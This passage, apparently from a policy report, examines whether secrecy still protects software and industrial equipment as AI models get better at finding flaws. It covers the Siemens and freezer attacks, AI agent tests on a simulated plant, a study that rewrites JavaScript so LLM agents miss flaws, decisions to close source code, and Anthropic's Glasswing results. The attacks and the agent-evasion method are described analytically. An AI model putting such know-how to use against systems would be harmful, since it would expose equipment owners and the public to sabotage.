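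The published cases are not typical either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. It has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), these were only the banned accounts for which the company had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques. People who gave up after a few requests probably left less detail, and excluding them would overstate the average attacker's capability.

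Anthropic judges how much AI helped by estimating what an operation would have required without it, and nobody can rerun the attacks without AI to check the estimate. Security companies and AI developers also benefit commercially when their products seem powerful or the threat seems large. Maschmeyer raises this concern about Anthropic's 2025 report, which some security researchers criticised for lacking technical evidence.

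The number and identity of attackers can be uncertain. CSIS attributes the Mexican breach to a single operator, while Maschmeyer describes a small, unidentified group. SecurityWeek names TeamPCP as the group behind the six-hour credential theft, whereas SiliconANGLE describes only a suspected financially motivated attacker. CSIS expects AI to make attribution harder, because code and messages written by the same models lack the habits and language errors that identify their authors.

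Investigators have long treated sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible for an attack, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. If a criminal group carried out an attack as good as a state's and left few other clues, analysts might well have blamed a government. Such mistakes could hide the growth in non-state capability that should follow if the argument is right.

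## Industrial controllers, firmware and other specialised equipment

Makers and owners of specialised equipment, such as freezer controllers, factory controllers and network appliances, have long relied on outsiders not knowing how the equipment works. In October 2026, attackers ruined food at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, by changing freezer settings. The French government blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but the attack needed very little skill.

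### Why this equipment relied on obscurity

A factory controller is harder to study than a common office program, which anyone can examine on a home computer. The controller may be expensive, run on an unusual chip, and exchange messages in a protocol that few other products use. Few people understand both the software and the machinery it runs, and many of them work for manufacturers, plants or maintenance firms. In the cost model, these obstacles raise *C*ᵤ, the cost of understanding the system.

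Owners often keep specialised equipment for decades because replacing it means stopping production and retesting everything. For the same reason, they seldom install updates, and once the maker ends support there may be none to install. If someone does find a flaw, it can remain exploitable for years.

Obscurity also made it easier to leave out stronger protection. Engineers designed many industrial protocols for wiring inside a single site and assumed that anyone able to send a command was allowed to. Suppose the door controller opens the door whenever it receives the right message, without checking who sent it. An attacker who knows the message format doesn't need to find a programming mistake, because the controller is working as designed.

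That may be tolerable on a private network. But many owners have since connected such equipment to the internet so that technicians can adjust it remotely, perhaps hoping that nobody would notice one device among billions. That hope was outdated well before language models could help anyone find these devices. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, opened in 2009 and now has several competitors.

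A successful attack on a rare controller is weak evidence that AI has defeated secrecy, because the attackers may have used public knowledge against a device that was online without a proper password, rather than working out something the maker had hidden.

### The Siemens warning

On 19 August 2026 NSA (2026) announced a warning from five US agencies about attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, a family that includes the models Stuxnet attacked. According to the notice, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers used AI to write scripts from publicly available information about the controllers and to revise those scripts quickly. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies write that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed for such work, but they give no figures and do not explain how they know that AI wrote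 the scripts.

The scripts used an open-source library that can read and change a controller's memory. Other people had already worked out Siemens's protocol and published their work, so AI did not have to. The attackers found controllers through internet-scanning services, then relied on known flaws and on default or minimal authentication.

AI mainly saved the attackers the work of turning public knowledge into working tools. That could enable attacks by people who know little about industrial equipment, but it differs from exposing a secret. A private network or a properly configured password would have hindered these attackers, while more secrecy from Siemens would have made little difference.

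The agencies think the attackers were testing their techniques and reading the controllers' memory to learn about each site, probably in preparation for sabotage. The agencies do not name the attackers or say how many controllers they reached. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". Automation may help defenders notice such activity, since the agencies advise owners to look for connections that behave like a script rather than a human operator.

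### The freezer attacks

Commercial freezers periodically warm up to melt the ice that collects inside them. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers set this defrost cycle to high temperatures at about 700 French sites, according to Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report. The heat spoiled large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires. The victims included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The attackers also changed alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026).

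A second wave followed on the night of 1 November and reached at least 11 European countries. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reported more than 50 affected stores in Belgium alone. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the security company Sekoia, reports that attackers reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to reach 110°C before staff intervened.

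There is no reliable total for the damage. The usual figure for France, up to tens of millions of euros, is an estimate by people in the supermarket business. The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) mentions one of these people.

Accounts of how the attackers got in differ in emphasis. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords" (ABC News, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, 2026). Sekoia emphasises old software. According to IntelFusions' summary, Sekoia counted more than 2,700 refrigeration systems made by the Danish company Danfoss that were reachable from the internet on 11 October. About 1,700 were in France. Most ran outdated firmware with known flaws, some of which researchers had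 disclosed only in August. Both accounts may be right, since the attackers could have got into different devices in different ways, and some victims had equipment from another maker, Copeland.

Attackers already knew about these controllers. Martin reports that Danfoss mentioned two earlier campaigns in an October 2025 newsletter. One hit Russian supermarkets at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, before ChatGPT existed, and the other hit 40 stores in Israel. Danfoss said all the stores had lacked adequate protection from the internet. In the same newsletter, it confirmed that it was ending support for these older products.

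Sekoia's decoy controllers recorded attackers using a new exploit, according to IntelFusions, which suggests fresh work on the devices. It is unclear whether the exploit relied on an unknown flaw or a published one, or whether it played any part in the October attack. If somebody found an unknown flaw by analysing the firmware, secrecy failed to keep that flaw hidden. Exposure and poor upkeep are enough to explain what happened to most victims.

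No published evidence shows that the attackers used AI. The French report does not mention it, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin on 2 November that it did not yet know. France blames the freezer attack on the CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that this group had asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers, including their default passwords, but had gained little that ordinary public tools could not provide. The group may have used AI again in 2026, though it would not have needed to.

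### Who attacked the freezers

The French government's evidence against Shahid Kaveh, the Revolutionary Guards unit behind the CyberAv3ngers, is partly circumstantial. Whoever attacked the freezers used the same infrastructure to scout industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, with techniques that the unit had used since at least April. They also used the unit's usual scanning tool. A propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure.

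The shared infrastructure is the most persuasive of these clues, because it connects the freezer attack to other operations. The scanning tool and the publicity are weaker evidence, since other attackers can use the same tool and an outlet can publicise an attack that its allies did not carry out. The choice of country is also weak evidence. France had 63% of the exposed Danfoss systems, so an attacker with no interest in French politics might also have done most of the damage there. The French intelligence services contributed to the report and may have better evidence that they can't publish.

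Martin (2026) points out in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the report does not cover the November wave. On 4 November, two pro-Russian groups claimed to have attacked the freezers. In *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, Shakirov (2026) gives good reasons to doubt them: they offered no evidence and made the claim only after someone else had suggested it. Romania's national cybersecurity director did not suspect any state.

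DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) says that outsiders have verified neither the French account nor the Russian one. It calls the method "trivial" and says that any individual who found the exposed systems could have used it. The attacks are therefore a poor test of whether AI gives small groups state-level capability. If Iran was responsible, a state caused widespread damage with a method that small groups could already use. The French report also says that Shahid Kaveh had scripts for finding and controlling Siemens, Schneider and Rockwell equipment by June 2024, well before the strongest models in the tests appeared.

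### The British response

Horne told reporters that NCSC staff worked through the night after the November wave to contact organisations whose vulnerable equipment was online. He called the attack "just the foothills" and blamed companies that had done "tech on the cheap", according to The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). The NCSC expects AI to help hackers find old flaws on a large scale. This forecast is plausible, but it is not evidence about the freezers.

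Britain also ran a larger operation in secret. In late October two security firms, Omega Solutions and Pen Test Partners, found a weak-password problem in temperature controllers made by the British company Resource Data Management. According to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK agencies coordinate secret operation to secure refrigeration devices* (2026), the NCSC, the environment department and the Food Standards Agency then coordinated work to secure tens of thousands of devices. Supermarkets took hundreds offline every day for a week, and some workers had to monitor temperatures. That rate covers several thousand devices at most in a week, so either owners secured many others another way or the figure leaves out some of the companies involved.

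The public learned of the operation on 20 November, when Ingham (2026), in *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive*, and others reported it. By then, owners had had about three weeks to act. Secrecy was useful because it briefly hid the problem while people dealt with it. It would have been a poor permanent defence, since an attacker can discover a weak password without a leaked document.

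### Firewalls and other network appliances

Firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways, unlike freezer controllers, usually have to be reachable by everyone on the internet. They sit at the edge of an organisation's network, where they let remote staff in and keep other people out. Their firmware is mostly closed, and owners often cannot inspect it or install their own security software on the appliance. The secrecy that hinders an attacker can therefore also prevent the owner from noticing a break-in.

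Attackers have nevertheless studied these products closely, because one flaw may give them access to thousands of organisations, which is well worth the effort of understanding the firmware.

The US telecommunications company Verizon measured a steep rise in such attacks in its 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of the breaches it analysed, up from about 15% a year earlier. Network appliances at the edge accounted for 22% of those cases, up from 3%. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives the appliances' share of all the breaches:

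0.15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.5%

0.20 × 0.22 ≈ 4.4%

So the share rose roughly tenfold in a year. AI is an unlikely cause, because the later breaches happened between November 2023 and October 2024, when models were far worse at reverse engineering than those of 2026. A yearly percentage can also change a lot when many attackers use the same few serious flaws at once, or when different organisations contribute data. To isolate an effect of AI, researchers would have to compare how quickly people found flaws in similar appliances before and after capable agents appeared, and allow for any change in the number of people looking.

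The Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents searched appliance firmware for new flaws provides more direct evidence. The attackers did learn something the makers had tried to hide, and AI did much of the work. They might have managed without it, because skilled people had been finding flaws in such firmware for years.

Attackers can also steal a vendor's source code, which leaves them little need to decompile its products, with or without a language model. In October 2025 F5, a maker of widely used network appliances, disclosed that a state-backed group had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed.

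### Systems unlike the training data

Models learn from public text and code, which contain far more about Windows and web servers than about any particular turbine controller. The models may therefore do worse on industrial equipment than their results on ordinary software suggest.

Scores were lower on a private file compressor than on a public one, which gives this objection some support, though the private one was also more complex. SLYP needed tools built for Windows services to confirm most of the flaws it found, and a maker of rare equipment might hope that nobody would bother to write such tools for its products.

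On the other hand, GPT-5.6 Sol did well on SRE-Bench's network protocols, which were not public. An attacker can also give an agent the maker's manuals, which supply some of what the model did not learn in training. Unfamiliar equipment slows attackers, but it will gradually slow them less as models get better at handling new material. The SRE-Bench agents, however, could check their work against a live server. An attacker who has no controller to experiment on must rely on the model's guesses untested or try them on the victim's equipment.

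The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested agents on a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, where a complete attack takes seven steps. In March 2026 it reported that the best models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and never more than three. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had also failed to complete the attack, but the model got stuck in the part of the network that resembles ordinary office computing, so this was poor evidence that industrial equipment was too unfamiliar for it. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

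The progress is striking, but the simulation is easier to attack than a real plant. No defenders try to stop the agent, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. It can fail seven times out of ten without consequences, whereas a failed attack on a real plant may alert the owner and end the attacker's access. Tests on a single simulated site also cannot show how well a model would handle the variety of equipment in use.

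### Understanding the physical process

Someone who can read a controller's memory may still not know what the machinery is doing. The number 412 in one memory location could be a temperature of 41.2 degrees, a pressure, a motor speed or a count of finished bottles. The program may show how the controller uses the number, but not what equipment is connected to the controller. An agent can make a good guess by observing which values change together, but testing the guess means altering a running process that people may be monitoring.

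How much this protects a plant depends on what the attacker wants. The freezer attackers changed settings that maintenance staff use every day, and needed to know little more than that heat spoils food. Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage centrifuges without being detected, so they needed similar machines to practise on. A model that explains the controller's code supplies only part of the knowledge needed for an attack like that. Stolen engineering drawings could supply more, and a model could help an intruder read them quickly. Owners should therefore not assume that someone already in a plant's office network will be unable to learn the plant's layout.

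Some safeguards work even if the attacker fully understands the system. DomainTools Investigations reports that the blood service lost no stored products because independent monitoring revealed the rise in temperature. Designers can also restrict what a controller will do. According to ABC News, a butcher in Athens found that someone had set a refrigeration unit to 150°C, a temperature no butcher would need. A fixed upper limit would have rejected that command, whoever sent it. A separately wired switch that cuts the power when a freezer overheats would not depend on the controller.

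## What secrecy still protects

Few systems rely only on safeguards that work whatever the attacker knows, such as a fixed temperature limit. For the others, the protection that secrecy still provides depends on what the owner is hiding and whether attackers can get a copy of it.

### Keys, servers and shipped programs

Strong keys and passwords keep nearly all their value, since easier guessing makes almost no difference to a long random number. But models make it easier to find keys that someone has left in the open. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, describes how Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane used Claude models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies. Two-thirds contained leaked credentials or other weaknesses. The Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft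 credential in public code for 18 months, and it gave access to all of the organisation's SharePoint sites.

Code that never leaves a server is harder to examine because outsiders can only probe it. But Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, points out that a large part of any web application is sent to the user's browser, including some of the rules for checking input. On SRE-Bench, agents often worked out a server's protocol from the client program alone. Outsiders still have to send an unusual request to see how the server handles it, and the owner may notice.

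An attacker who finds a flaw in custom server code can also use it against fewer victims, which makes the search less worthwhile. Schneier argued on his blog, Schneier on Security, that more diverse software therefore helps defenders.

A shipped binary has neither advantage. An attacker can study it offline indefinitely and give the same copy to each new model. Any protection against analysis therefore has to outlast the product, and the protections in SRE-Bench barely hindered the best model available in 2026.

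### Hardening JavaScript against agents

Code on web pages is even harder to keep secret, because developers often distribute JavaScript as source code. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether a developer can rewrite such a program so that it behaves the same but misleads an AI agent looking for flaws. They tried changes on one agent and kept those that made it miss known flaws. Their tool, AntiAgent, applies these changes throughout a new program without needing the locations of its flaws.

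The test used 40 real applications averaging about 37,000 lines of code each. Each had one known flaw that became public only after the models were released, so the models could not have memorised it. The agents had no web access. The table converts the average results of three runs into numbers of flaws.

| Agent | Model | Flaws found in the originals, of 40 | Flaws found after hardening | Reports that were real, before and after |
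|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 18 | 78%, 49% |
| OpenAnt | GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 14 | 52%, 41% |
| ZCode | GLM-5.3 | 28 | 11 | 38%, 32% |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 12 | 82%, 59% |

Each agent missed between 52.0% and 60.7% of the flaws it had found before. Claude Code, which had found every flaw, missed 55%, so its skill at ordinary analysis helped it little. The searches also became more expensive, but not by enough to deter anyone. Claude Code's bill for all 40 programs rose from about $34 to $82, or roughly $2 a program.

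The drawbacks for the developer were also small. The hardened programs took 11% longer to run and were 37% larger, but they passed all 10,062 of their projects' tests. Hardening a program cost $1.94 on average. A conventional tool for scrambling JavaScript reduced detection less, more than doubled both running time and size, and made about 12% of the tests fail.

Tian and colleagues tested Kerckhoffs's concern, that the enemy may know the method, by giving Codex information about the defense. Codex had found 25 flaws in the original programs and 12 after hardening. It found 15 when they warned it that the program might be defended, and 17 when they also described the kinds of change and stripped out comments and unused code. The informed agent thus recovered five of the 13 flaws that hardening had hidden from it, but still found eight fewer than in the originals.

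That is a respectable result for a form of obscurity, but a better-prepared attacker might do more than change an agent's instructions. The researchers found their changes by experimenting on an agent, so an attacker could presumably buy or build the same tool and experiment until an agent learned to overcome it. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra. That model's success against SRE-Bench's protections may not carry over to AntiAgent's, which target the way an agent investigates code.

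The defence depends on attackers not having an unaltered copy of the program. That rules out most open-source programs, including any in the test whose originals an attacker could download. The defence suits a company that keeps its original code private and sends only the hardened version to browsers. The company can still search the original, so in Anderson's terms hardening makes flaws harder to find for attackers but not for the maker. It also makes them harder to find for outside researchers who would have reported them.

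Hardening repaired nothing. The proofs of concept for all 40 flaws worked just as well on the hardened programs.

### Cal.com's decision

Some owners of open code have tried a simpler form of hiding. Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, stopped publishing its production code on 14 April 2026 after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet compares open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", because anyone can now have an AI search a public codebase systematically for flaws, which used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

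Pumfleet adds that commercial AI security services each find different flaws, so the company could not tell what was secure. If two good scanners find different flaws, an attacker using a third may find one that both missed, and that may be enough for an attack. Closing the code stops outsiders from running their own scanners on the current version, though scanners will still differ in what they find.

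The announcement gives no figures for attacks on Cal.com or for flaws found in its code. It mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the "BSD kernel" for which AI supposedly produced working exploits within hours. The Linux news site It's FOSS points out that this was the OpenBSD flaw, which Anthropic had described as a way to crash a machine.

Open-source developers objected quickly. FOSS Force called the decision security through obscurity and predicted that it would fail. The label is accurate, but obscurity may still be useful for a program on a server, where it has always worked better than in a shipped product.

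Discourse argues that models can attack compiled programs and live services without source code, so closing a repository mainly reduces the number of defenders who can see the whole system. The evidence for compiled programs is good, but Discourse offers no measurements for live services. Doria and colleagues found that source code added little to a model's understanding of two programs compared with decompiled code. An attacker facing Cal.com's servers has neither source nor decompiled code, so hiding the source could make a much bigger difference there.

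Discourse also reports that its latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues that AI scans had found. Its own team ran those scans, and a closed-source company could scan its own code too, so the fixes are a good argument for scanning but a weak one for openness. Discourse's observation that 13 years of public code had produced no evidence of harm is also a weak argument for openness, because attackers had no capable models for most of those years.

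Discourse suspects that companies in Cal.com's position are really worried about competitors copying their code, or about demanding communities and investors, but it presents no evidence that this was true of Cal.com. Swire had noted the competitive motive for secrecy long before, and a company can have both competitive and security motives.

### Copies and shared components

Closing a repository does not remove the copies other people have made. Cal.com is in a better position than most because it had already rewritten important parts of its production code, including those that handle logins and data, so an old copy reveals little about them. However, the company also released a version of its code for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, and any flaw present in both versions is still publicly visible.

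Old copies of source code lose value gradually. Suppose a company replaces a fifth of its code each year. After three years, 0.8³, or about 51%, of the code in an old copy would still be in use, along with many of its flaws. Closing the code therefore protects new code immediately, but the old code stays exposed until the company rewrites it.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, had less reason to expect secrecy to help. Its staff guidance made all source code repositories "private by default" from 11 May 2026, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, replied in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that it was too late to hide the code because others had already collected it. Kimmich and John's *Open by Default After AI*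 (2026) reports that independent researchers had archived the affected repositories by mid-May. Estimates of the number of repositories closed by then ranged from nearly 200 to over 850.

*The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes one enthusiast's public archive of some of this withdrawn government code. Most of what List saw there was mundane, such as website code and the scripts behind statistical reports. Much of it would be of little use to an attacker, so hiding it would not have achieved much.

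Shared components are a bigger obstacle to keeping code secret. Most applications include open-source libraries that thousands of other products also use, and those libraries stay public even if the application's owner hides its own code. Patient Safety Learning reports that NHS England acted after researchers with access to Mythos warned it about flaws in open-source software used across the health service. If the flaws were in shared software, closing NHS England's own repositories would not have concealed them. One of the researchers said restricting access "will not improve security".

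The British government's digital service published contrary advice three days after the NHS deadline. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* accepts that public source code modestly reduces an attacker's uncertainty and that AI may increase this advantage, but still recommends openness by default. Under the guidance, a team that wants an exception should say who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow. The guidance gives no measurements, so "modestly" is a judgement, but requiring a specific threat is a sensible way to separate a sensitive system from a public web page.

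NHS England has not followed this advice. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) found no sign of a reversal by 23 November. About a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code.

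Kimmich and John argue that closing code makes little sense as a response to one powerful model, because open-weight models catch up within months. They cite a July 2026 analysis by the AI Security Institute that put the gap in cyber skills at four to five months. Such a short gap is a good reason not to close code temporarily and hope that the danger passes. But public code becomes more exposed as more attackers obtain capable models, so the argument does little to support leaving code open.

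### The loss of outside reviewers

Closing code also excludes people who would have reported flaws. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) calls independent inspection a fundamental part of security. Discourse says that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches to its software, and that researchers do better work when they don't have to reverse-engineer it first.

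How much an owner loses by closing its code depends on whether outsiders read the code and report flaws. A popular forum program attracts such readers, while a script that produces health statistics may never have had one. An outside researcher found the Planning Inspectorate's credential because the code was public, but nobody had reported it for 18 months, and any attacker could have used it during that time. Closing the repository at that point would not have made the credential safe again, so the owner had to cancel it.

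AI may make outside reviewers less necessary. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has held weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to scan the government's public code. The same models can scan private code for its owner. Outside reports are also becoming harder to reward. Discourse has paused cash payments for them because it can no longer judge fairly who deserves the money now that AI finds so many flaws.

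But an owner's staff may all miss the same flaws, and a single model may also miss some. If different scanners find different flaws, as Pumfleet says, then a variety of reviewers can find more of them, just as the variety of attackers that Cal.com wanted to exclude could. A closed company can replace some of that variety by paying outside auditors and using several models. Whether it does this probably matters more than whether its repository is public.

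### Obscurity as an added layer

Few of these critics would insist that an organisation publish a map of its internal network. The government guidance that recommends open code also tells teams to remove internal machine names, network addresses, administrators' login pages and the thresholds that trigger security alarms. Publishing these details would attract no useful reviewers and could help an intruder avoid mistakes.

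Suppose that every attempt to connect to a machine on an office network has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. An intruder with a map who needs only five connections escapes notice with probability

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

One who has to try 100 machines to find the right one escapes with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the best argument for hiding a network's layout. An intruder who doesn't know the layout has to make more attempts, and these can set off alarms. This only helps if the owner responds to the alarms. An AI agent that interprets configuration files well may need fewer attempts, as seems to have happened with the ShinyHunters affiliates' agents, but one that guesses badly may set off more alarms than a careful person would. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

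Hiding source code can also discourage casual attackers. Discourse estimates that a full AI scan of its public code would cost about $2,000 at retail prices or $50 with a subscription. To look for flaws in a closed service, an attacker must probe it while it is running and risk being noticed or blocked, so many would choose an easier target. However, most casual attackers rely on stolen passwords and published flaws, which still work when the source code is secret.

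The other benefit is delay. If attackers would find a flaw after one month in public code but after six months in hidden code, hiding the code gives an owner who finds the flaw after three months another three months to fix it before attackers find it. For an owner who never searches, hiding the code only delays the attack by five months.

Critics of obscurity reply that owners will mistake the delay for safety. The government guidance warns that private code can reduce the urgency of fixing flaws, and says that teams must not use privacy as a substitute for maintenance. Discourse similarly says that public code makes its developers work harder because they expect attackers to read it. That may be true of Discourse, but public code did not have this effect at the Planning Inspectorate.

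This objection is about how owners behave, and there is little systematic evidence on that. It doesn't apply to an owner who searches hidden code as thoroughly as if it were public. Such an owner could have its source code stolen, as F5 did in 2025, and suffer a brief disruption rather than a disaster. An owner who has stopped searching is again relying mainly on secrecy, and the flaws can be just as serious when someone finally finds them.

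The table compares the main kinds of secret as they stand in late 2026.

| Kind of secret | What an attacker can obtain | What AI makes cheaper | What remains protected | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong keys and passwords | Nothing, unless someone leaks them | Searching code and files for leaked ones | Nearly everything, if the owner can replace them quickly | Strong |
| Code that stays on a server | Its responses, and any code it sends to browsers and apps | Probing the service and interpreting its responses | Internal logic, and the owner's chance to notice probing | Weak; mostly argument |
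| Shipped binary | The whole program, for unlimited study | Reading the code and finding flaws | Original names and comments, and some delay | Strong that models find flaws; weak on the remaining delay |
| Original source of hardened JavaScript | The altered source code | Analysis, though agents miss many flaws | Some flaws, unless attackers adapt or get the original | Moderate; one experiment with 40 programs |
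| Open code that its owner has closed | Old copies and shared components | Searching copies for flaws still in use | Mainly code written after the closure | Good that copies survive; none on whether attacks fall |
| Details of one network | Whatever an intruder can see from inside | Interpreting configurations and choosing the next step | Some time, if someone is watching | Weak; case reports only |
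| Knowledge of an unfixed flaw | Rumours, and eventually the fix | Finding the flaw again and comparing versions | A short head start for repairs | Strong for published fixes; weak for rumours |

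## Whether owners can repair flaws as fast as outsiders find them

The maker of a program can search it for flaws under much better conditions than an outsider can. It has the source code, may still employ the people who designed the program, and can test each version before release. If its engineers find a flaw then, they can correct it cheaply, and attackers never get a published fix to study.

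Some makers cannot use these advantages. If the company that made the door controller has closed, the building managers who own the controllers have neither the source code nor anyone to ask about it. If the company survives but has lost the source code of an old model, its engineers must work from the binary, as an attacker would. Unlike an attacker, they need a reconstruction accurate enough to install on thousands of doors.

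A financially healthy maker may also choose to stop updating a product. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft planned to end updates for Windows 10 in October 2025, but has since extended them to October 2027. The first extension followed considerable pushback from customers. Buyers of an obscure controller could hardly organise similar pushback.

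### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It offered Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, most of them makers of software that many other organisations rely on, and withheld the model from the public. The company widened the project in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it merged the project with its scheme for verified security professionals, creating three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

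The first results appeared in May, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the 1,752 valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and predicted nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that the unassessed reports are as accurate as the assessed ones.

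Maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, that it normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that it had probably missed some fixes made without a public notice. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws and so excludes the slowest repairs.

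By September, the 90 days had passed for all the May reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes of any severity in Anthropic's public ledger that month. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, put the total at 217 by 9 November. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws in the same two months.

The 217 fixes amount to about one for every ten of the 2,096 flaws that the September ledger listed as reported. They are only 0.6% of the 37,966 suspected flaws, but most of those had never reached a maintainer. The one-in-ten figure may be too low, because Anthropic did not update the ledger from May until early September and may still be slow to record fixes.

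In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that human checking was the bottleneck. To get reports out sooner, its new service, OSS Scanner, sends them unreviewed to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026).

Organisations that repair their own code seem to do so faster. In about three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these customers not having to wait for volunteers. The comparison with the 75 open-source patches is rough, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Mozilla, which pays developers to work on its open-source Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Having paid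 staff may therefore matter more than whether the code is open or closed.

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first month. Anthropic does not say how many of these were in closed products or how many the partners fixed.

### Microsoft's record updates

Microsoft publishes the best figures of any maker of closed software. It releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Microsoft's *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 974 flaws, a record at the time.

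The lower figure of 966, which Antipov used, matches the count by the news site BleepingComputer. *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes 966 flaws, 2 zero-days* (Gandalf_The_Grey, 2026), a post on a security forum, reproduces the site's explanation that it counts only flaws whose fixes Microsoft released on the Tuesday itself and leaves out 204 from earlier in the month. Nobody seems to have listed the eight flaws that separate this count from Microsoft's own total of 974. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft fixes record 964 flaws, including 2 exploited zero-days* (2026) counts only the 964 flaws that customers had to patch, leaving out ten that affect cloud services or have fixes that Microsoft applies itself.

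Microsoft fixed 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and 1,094 in November, according to *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). October alone exceeded the total for 2020, the previous record year, when Microsoft fixed 1,261. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 fixes in 2026 by 10 November, and that a year earlier it was issuing around 100 a month.

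Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase but has not said how many of the September flaws AI found. The most specific figure is from May, when an internal system called MDASH found 16 of more than 137 flaws, or about 12%, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026). Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) also credits better automation and more outside researchers. It says AI was finding further flaws, mostly of familiar types, in code the company's engineers had already studied closely. In July, Microsoft warned customers that its AI agents would cause a surge in updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026). AI is probably the main cause of a tenfold rise within a year, but its exact share is unknown.

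Attacks have not risen at the same rate. Microsoft knew of attackers using two of September's flaws, one of October's and one of November's before the fixes came out. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a flaw-finding programme, wrote in November that this makes sense because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed software. If Childs is right, Microsoft's access to its own source code still gives it a lead. But the counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and SLYP found 31 flaws in Windows services without the source code.

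Customers still have to install the fixes. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so the 723 Windows flaws in the September release needed only 32 separate updates, and a tenfold rise in flaws does not require ten times as many installations. But companies have more changed code to test before they install it, and attackers have more fixes to study. Attackers may now need only hours to turn a fix into an exploit.

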